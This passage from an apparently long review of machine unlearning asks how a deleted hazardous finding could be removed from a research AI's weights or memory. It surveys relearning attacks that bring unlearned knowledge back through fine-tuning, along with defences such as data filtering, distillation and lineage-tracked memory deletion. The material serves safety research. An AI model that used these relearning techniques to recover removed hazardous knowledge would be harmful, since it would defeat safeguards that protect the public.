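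The table shows results for gradient ascent. The score measures how much of the original model's answer reappears in the new answer in the same order.

| Removed subject | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Hazardous science | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

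Retraining on more relevant text generally raised the score more. Hu and colleagues write that retraining raised the score in every case, but for famous people, retraining on the filler text lowered it for all three unlearning methods they tested. After gradient ascent, the model's answers about hazardous science were close to gibberish, so any training that restored normal sentences could have raised the score, which measures overlap with the original answers, without restoring the knowledge.

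Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two more problems with BLUR in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. BLUR trained for one pass through each text, so the model got more updates from longer texts. The scores also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On *Harry Potter*, even the filler worked about as well as the other texts.

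They propose that sentence structure matters more than subject. To test this, they made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 unlearn ten invented authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test questions. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

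$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The similarly worded set averaged 0.45 and the set about the same authors 0.23.

The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more names than the questions about the same authors, across all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions restored names within a few training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the authors' names. An answer counted only if it gave the invented name exactly, so the model could hardly have guessed it from questions about other people.

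An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a standard phrase and a name. Unlearning made the phrase much less likely but had less effect on the name, so when retraining on other authors restored the phrase, the name came back with it. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the questions in varied forms before unlearning, the method suppressed the names more directly. After 50 unlearning steps on these questions, no names returned, and the model also kept more of its knowledge about other authors.

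This matters for a scientist AI because laboratory reports tend to follow a template. If unlearning E mostly suppressed the template, training on the next batch of harmless reports could accidentally bring E back. Screening new data for mentions of the catalyst would not prevent this. The laboratory would do better to unlearn many differently worded versions of the report.

### Why later training can undo a deletion

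Large language models are too complicated for researchers to read a fact directly from the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks small enough for this. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". It should answer yes if at least one clause holds. Each clause stands for a piece of knowledge, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights.

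The researchers erased one clause and then retrained the network on either that clause or the others. The table shows the median number of passes through the data before the network recognised the erased clause 80% of the time, up to a limit of 60 passes. Distance compares the direction of the clause's weights before and after erasure. A distance of 0 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles.

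| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on other clauses only | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vectors | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never recovered | about 1 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the clause's weights, so the networks stopped recognising the clause but kept almost all of its structure. Distillation trains a second network to copy the first only on the other clauses, so the second network never builds that structure. The earlier Korean experiment gave a similar result for a model that started from random weights and was trained to copy another.

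Training on the other clauses might have undone the erasure by chance, since the erased weights were so close to the originals. To check, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction of the weight changes during retraining and erasure. On average, between 91% and 100% of the movement in retraining lay along the same line as the erasure. For a clause with four variables, random movement would average about 42%. Relearning therefore seems to move the weights back along the path of the erasure, probably because the network stores different clauses in partly shared features.

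In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a related mechanism for large models. They recorded a Llama model's internal values while it processed the removed material and found that most of the variation in those values lay along a few dominant directions. Unlearning mainly changed the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed less of the change along the minor directions.

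Their theory treats the model as approximately linear near its current weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $T$ the number of relearning steps, the share of the change that relearning reverses is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction. Relearning then reverses 95% of the change along it, but only 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

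The researchers therefore designed a method, MCU, that ignores the dominant directions when it decides what to unlearn. They applied it on top of an existing unlearning method, MLP Breaking, and tested it with Deeb and Roger's split. They also tried CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates themselves. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts. The first row is for the original model before any unlearning, and the other rows are for models after retraining. Guessing would score about 25%.

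| Method | Historical dates | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 51.5 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 49.5 | 52.0 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 39.4 | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and MCU | 30.9 | 31.6 | 26.4 |

The combined method brought accuracy close to guessing and reduced general knowledge by little more than one percentage point, a large improvement on the methods from 2024. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU made little difference by itself. To test the theory, Xiao and colleagues also removed 32 middle-ranking or random directions instead of the top 32. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was then about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

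The dominant directions are the ones many texts share, which may be why text with the same sentence structure reverses unlearning so well. Applying this to E would take some adaptation, because Xiao and colleagues find the directions from a whole set of removed questions, and one laboratory report would provide much less data. The laboratory might have to add paraphrases or similar harmless reports.

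### Robust models and broken ones

A model may also fail to relearn because the unlearning has ruined it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used various methods to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then gave 11 of the resulting models the same amount of retraining. They also measured how much each method had changed the model's sensitivity to small changes in its weights, on both the hazardous material and ordinary Wikipedia text.

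| Effect of the unlearning method | Models | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on hazardous material, little on ordinary text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on ordinary text too | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The first and last groups regained the least accuracy, but this doesn't show that the removal was robust. The first group had forgotten almost nothing, so it had little to regain. The last group had collapsed. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions was at the level of guessing, but it had also lost related science that it should have kept, and its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

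Standard checks of a model's usefulness can miss a collapse. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usefulness score rose slightly under extremely aggressive unlearning, because the model kept repeating phrases such as "I don't know" and the score barely penalised this. A simple additional check would be to teach the cleaned system an unrelated harmless fact. If it learns that fact much more slowly than a never-saw model does, its slowness in relearning E is poor evidence that E is gone.

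Some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune, which could also be mistaken for removing knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Recent work usually compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model, which never saw the removed material because it is trained only on the data the other model should keep. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that handle images and text, gives both models the same amount of retraining and compares how fast they learn the removed material. High accuracy after retraining does not by itself suggest that traces of the material remained, because both models may have learned it during retraining.

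Without this baseline, even a dramatic failure is hard to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that a language model judge scored by far the best of eight at forgetting. The method's performance still suffered after one pass of retraining on the removed facts, but a model that had never seen those facts would have learned something from that pass too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes the comparison. Models treated with its method relearned the facts more slowly than models treated with three older methods, but faster than a model retrained without the facts.

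Choi and colleagues came closest to matching a model that never saw the removed data. Their unlearning method adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, whereas most methods adjust each number in it separately. They made small Llama models unlearn a tenth of a dataset about invented authors, then retrained the models on a tenth of the removed data. During the retraining, they measured how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could produce the rest. The model that never saw the data continued to need much of the answer, and the unlearned model stayed close to it throughout when NPO was the unlearning objective.

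This is encouraging for a laboratory with one late finding, because the models had learned about the invented authors by fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about knowledge from original training. Choi and colleagues also tested their method on hazardous knowledge from original training, but in that test they measured only forgetting and general ability, not relearning. Xiao and colleagues measured relearning of hazardous knowledge, but compared their results only with the original model and with chance.

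### Original trace or derived belief?

None of these tests shows where the surviving information was. A model that has unlearned the year Juan Carlos I became king may still retain the fact that Franco died in 1975. Retraining might revive the original fact, or it might make the model more likely to deduce the answer from Franco's death, as in the deductions described in the previous section. The invented birthdays avoid this ambiguity because they can't be deduced from anything else in the model. They are good for detecting a residual trace, but useless for studying spread because they have no linked facts.

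Derived beliefs alone could speed up relearning of E, even if every trace of the record is gone. The usual training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. In the running example, it would start at 0.69 for a system that still gives E its raised probability of 0.5, and at 1.71 for a never-saw model, which gives E 0.18, so the first system would have less to learn.

An experimenter could use harmless findings to test whether deleted knowledge returns from a leftover trace of the training reports or from beliefs the system derived from them. Each report would contain a result with consequences for other beliefs and a random sample number with none. After deleting the reports, the experimenter would retrain the system on half of them and test it on the other half, as Deeb and Roger do. If the sample numbers came back, the system must have kept a trace of the original reports,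 because no derived belief could supply the numbers. If only the results came back, they probably came from derived beliefs, but the system may have learned the results more thoroughly than the numbers and kept a trace of only the results.

A stronger control would be a model that has the derived beliefs but never saw the original report. The experimenter would train a never-saw model to match the cleaned system's probabilities for H, A and B, without mentioning E. The experimenter would then teach E to all three models and count the training steps each one needs. The numbers below are invented.

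| Model | Saw the record of E | Holds the derived beliefs | Steps to learn E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-saw | No | No | 100 |
| Never-saw, then given the derived beliefs | No | Yes | 70 |
| Cleaned system | Yes, then deleted | Yes | 40 |

Here the derived beliefs account for 30 steps of the cleaned system's head start, but not for the other 30. If the cleaned system had also needed 70 steps, the derived beliefs would be enough to account for its whole head start. In that case, the laboratory should work on H, A and B, because trying again to erase the report would achieve little.

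The result depends on copying all the derived beliefs. If E had also changed the system's view of some mechanism that the experimenter left out, the extra speed would look like a trace of the report. The experimenter could check by returning H, A and B to their original values in the cleaned system and repeating the test. Any remaining head start would have to come from the report or from an unlisted belief. Because these adjustments might also damage a trace by accident, the experimenter should adjust the same number of unrelated beliefs by similar amounts in a second copy of the system, as a control.

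## Comparison cases: systems that keep the finding out of the weights

A model that never trained on E has no trace of it to remove. Developers can build one by retraining without E or by screening E out of the data before training. They can also keep new findings in a separate memory, where deleting an entry doesn't require changing the weights.

### Retraining in pieces

Retraining from scratch is the standard way to achieve exact unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out that nobody can verify the result by inspecting the weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights. The proof has to come from the training procedure. They designed a procedure called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which reduces the computation needed for retraining.

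SISA splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, without exchanging information between the models. The models then vote on each answer. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the model before each addition, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the record.

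Suppose training one model on a million records takes 1,000 hours, and the time grows in proportion to the data. With 20 shards, each model takes 50 hours. If each shard has 50 slices and the total training time stays the same, removing a record takes about 2 hours from the last slice, 50 hours from the first, and about 34 hours on average.

A late finding such as E would probably be in a late slice, where removal is cheap. But E may also have led to a memo, a follow-up result and several saved explanations. If ten such records are scattered at random, they fall in about

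$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 8$$

of the 20 shards, and retraining those eight models in full takes about 400 hours. The laboratory could save time by keeping everything from one experiment in the same shard, provided it knows which records belong together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for data whose owners are likely to request deletion.

SISA's measured speed-ups were smaller than the best case. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight deletions from a simple dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss on difficult tasks to about two points, but that model's training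 data would also have to be free of the finding. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain.

SISA is also a poor fit for a scientist AI. If E is in one shard and the paper that connects E to H is in another, no model trains on both. This limits how far E can spread, but it also prevents the system from combining results, which is what it is built to do.

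### Rolling back to an earlier copy

A laboratory that saved a copy of the model before E arrived can return to that copy. But it then loses everything the model has learned since, and restoring that later material may bring E back.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, work out how much has to be redone in a running AI agent, whose state includes its conversation, notes, plans and cached internal values. Suppose a session has $T$ steps and the unwanted information enters at step $\tau$. The steps before $\tau$ are identical to those of an agent that never received it, so the operator can keep them. Any later step might have used the information. Unless the operator can trace the influence of each word, all of the later steps have to be rerun, which makes

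$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps in total. If the information enters at step 81 of a 100-step session, the operator reruns 20 steps.

In the main tests, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, deleting only the stored memory record left the information leaking in 86% to 100% of sessions, exactly as often as with no deletion. In a smaller test, cutting the information's own words out of the cached values left it recoverable in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had used those words to compute the values around them. Deleting the source and everything derived from it stopped the leaks, but the agent then lacked work it would have done had it never seen the information. Rerunning the later steps without the information stopped the leaks and restored that work.

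Another test checked for influence that the agent never put into words. A user expressed a preference against one of two similar providers and later withdrew it. After the researchers deleted the original statement but kept the agent's own notes, the agent still avoided that provider 80% of the time. It never stated the reason, so a search for mentions of the preference would have missed the problem. An agent that never saw the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, as did an agent whose later steps the researchers had rerun.

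The guarantee does not cover model weights or actions already taken in the outside world. It also assumes that later inputs would have been the same without the deleted information, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that people might have acted differently. For example, adding the follow-up experiment F to an old copy would leave H at 0.31, not 0.1. A rollback of the weights also has to leave out the explanations the system wrote after learning E, because they could teach it H again.

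### Filtering the data before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model resists learning a subject that its developers filtered out of its training data from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which could restore them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

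The filtered models scored no better than chance on a strict test of the excluded knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They needed a strict test because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice version. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

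This figure is for a whole subject. Someone who has the report of E could teach that one result to almost any model in far fewer steps. Filtering out a single finding helps because it leaves nothing in the model for retraining to recover, so an outsider has to supply the report.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but all the defences failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the passage. They see a possible advantage for companies that keep their weights private, which could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. A laboratory could handle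 E the same way, although an untrusted user who already knew H could still ask the system to reason from it.

The laboratory would have to recognise the danger before training, and a blocklist would miss harmless-looking documents that reveal E only in combination, like the distances that identified Paris. A stricter filter would catch more of them but discard more legitimate science. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods by adding documents with deliberately altered facts to the training data, but the filtered models' scores on the excluded subject often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

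Developers have also filtered data for scientific models. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Later studies have tested whether such exclusions survive further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests this for Evo 2, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered protein models with unfiltered ones of the same size.

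### Training a fresh model from an unlearned one

A developer can use distillation to get clean weights without filtering the original data. The developer first makes a model unlearn the finding, then trains a new, randomly initialised model to copy the first model's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that the new model learns the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones, as in their experiment with Korean. Their method, UNDO, instead starts with a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model, so the new model need not be trained from scratch. They also tested UNDO on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of no more than 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining, so they are much weaker evidence of durability than the filtering results.

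Because distillation copies a model's outputs, it can remove a residual trace of a finding but still pass on in full the beliefs derived from it. Suppose the unlearned model refuses to discuss E but still gives A and B probabilities of 0.45. The new model learns to give the same answers, so an outsider can still work back to H even if the new model's weights contain no trace of the report. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to correct H, A and B in the first model before copying it.

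### A research system that keeps its findings in notes

Some AI research systems store their results as text outside the language model. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes one that takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of the results to a structured store, and consults it to choose the next tasks. Its developers call the store a world model, although it holds summaries of results, not weighted theories like those in the Scientist AI design. At the end, the system writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a published paper or the code behind it.

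These citations would help a laboratory find the claims that rest directly on a deleted result. They would be less useful for finding work that the result prompted. In one run, Kosmos looked for reasons why certain brain cells are vulnerable to ageing:

1. It found a gene that was more active in the vulnerable cells, and saw that this activity fell with age.
2. It checked whether related genes made up for the fall, and found that nine of them had declined too.
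3. It proposed that the decline causes the cells to display a signal that leads immune cells to remove them.
4. It looked for matching changes in the immune cells and found them.

If someone deleted the first result, the later analyses would keep their own code and evidence, and together they would still support the proposed mechanism. The final claim's citation of the immune-cell analysis would be accurate, but it would not show that the system ran that analysis because of the first result. To restore the system to its earlier state, a laboratory would also need links from each task to the findings that prompted it.

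Deleting an entry can also leave copies of its content elsewhere. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that an agent memory generated 967 new entries from 2,795 conversation turns, and that later entries can draw on earlier ones. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of a database and in backups. One version of Mem0, a widely used memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

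### What survives a deletion from memory

Earlier experiments with private codes showed that a summary can preserve a deleted message. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in which no remaining entry states the secret. They designed 456 secrets and placed them in conversations averaging 2,893 turns. At least one turn stated each secret openly, and others supported it without stating it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name its owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. Each secret could be deduced from about 16 different combinations of supporting turns, but deleting three well-chosen turns was enough, on average, to break them all.

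The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a memory that stores every turn word for word and writes no summaries. The middle column gives the percentage of secrets the system recovered through its own search. The last column shows the results when the same model received all the surviving evidence.

| What the researchers deleted | Recovered by the system's search | Recovered from surviving evidence |
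|---|---|---|
| The open statements | 59.9 | 98.2 |
| Also the ten turns the search ranked highest | 22.6 | 60.1 |
| Also ten turns the model chose from the top twenty | 10.3 | 44.3 |

Across five memory designs and four models, deleting the open statements and everything derived from them left 85% to 99% of the secrets recoverable from the surviving evidence. Testing only the system's own answers would have made this deletion look almost successful. When the researchers also removed the supporting turns, recovery fell to zero, so the model had not been guessing.

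The main difficulty was finding the right turns to delete. Letting the model choose from a larger pool helped more than deleting everything in the original pool of twenty. Chains such as the one from the firm to the spouse were especially hard to break, because the turns that complete them may share no words with the deletion request. In the word-for-word memory, about 70% of the secrets that depended on these chains survived the last deletion, compared with less than 20% of those that depended on adding up several values.

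Most current memory systems do not get this far. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 135 requests to forget, some about facts that the conversation only implied. No system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests. The standard was demanding, because a system also had to keep unrelated memories and resist attempts to extract the fact. Some systems merely stored the request as a new message. Another system deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

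### The price of complete records

If a memory records the source of every entry, a system can use those records to find what to delete. *Stashbird* (2026) presents a system that removes a stored relation only when no other conversation supports it, much as a truth maintenance system keeps a belief that has another justification. The *Stashbird* system also keeps some unsupported entries, emptied of their content, to connect their neighbours. If the deleted finding was hazardous, an empty entry between a catalyst and a reaction might still be a clue to it.

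In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to summaries, saved tool outputs and learned skills after their source was deleted, corrected or replaced. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. Their own method withdraws every affected item at once, then rebuilds those it can from the remaining sources. With complete records, it left none of the outdated items in use.

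In doing so, the method lost some useful material. After deletions in a set of tool-use tasks, it rebuilt only 22.4% of the items it classified as repairable. In a set of long memory tasks, it rebuilt 5.1%, mostly because the other items could not exist without the deleted source. Trying every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, and took considerably more resources.

The records also have to be almost complete. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8% in use. A single missing link hides every item that depends on it. If a chain of 19 links connects an item to its source, and each link has a 99% chance of being on record, the whole chain is intact only about 83% of the time.

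A scientist AI would need a link for every inference, including those it makes silently while deciding what to investigate. Nobody can record the silent ones from the outside, so the laboratory would have to either make the system write down its reasons or, as Yao and colleagues do, treat everything after E as affected. The second option is safer but loses more unrelated work.

Keeping findings in memory also helps only if they stay there. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes an agent that can answer from its weights, its memory or a web search, so deletion has to cover all three. Zhao and colleagues tested a system with outdated information in both its memory and a small trained addition to its weights. Removing the information only from the weights left 83.4% of later actions relying on it. Removing it only from the memory reduced this to zero but barely changed what the weights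 had learned. If a laboratory fine-tunes its language model on the system's own reports, it loses much of the advantage of keeping E out of the weights.

### When other evidence brings the finding back

Keeping E out of the weights still matters even if a never-saw model can work it out from older science that points to H, because that independent support is seldom as strong as the experiment itself. Suppose older results had already raised the probability of H to 0.4. A system that never saw E would give the result a probability of 0.42. After learning E, the system would raise H to 0.86 and expect a repeat of the experiment to give the same result with a probability of 0.79. Clean deletion would bring that back down to 0.42, but not to the 0.18 of a system without the older results, because removing only the effects of E leaves the older evidence in place. The never-saw model therefore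 shows how much deletion can achieve, and whether the laboratory still has to block answers or remove older science.

Support from the experiment's raw data is easier to avoid. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos measurements from a study of cooling in mouse brains, but not its unpublished conclusions. Kosmos identified the same main chemical pathway as the human researchers, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched theirs. If a laboratory deleted its report of E but left the measurements in its system's files, the system could repeat the analysis and reach the same result.
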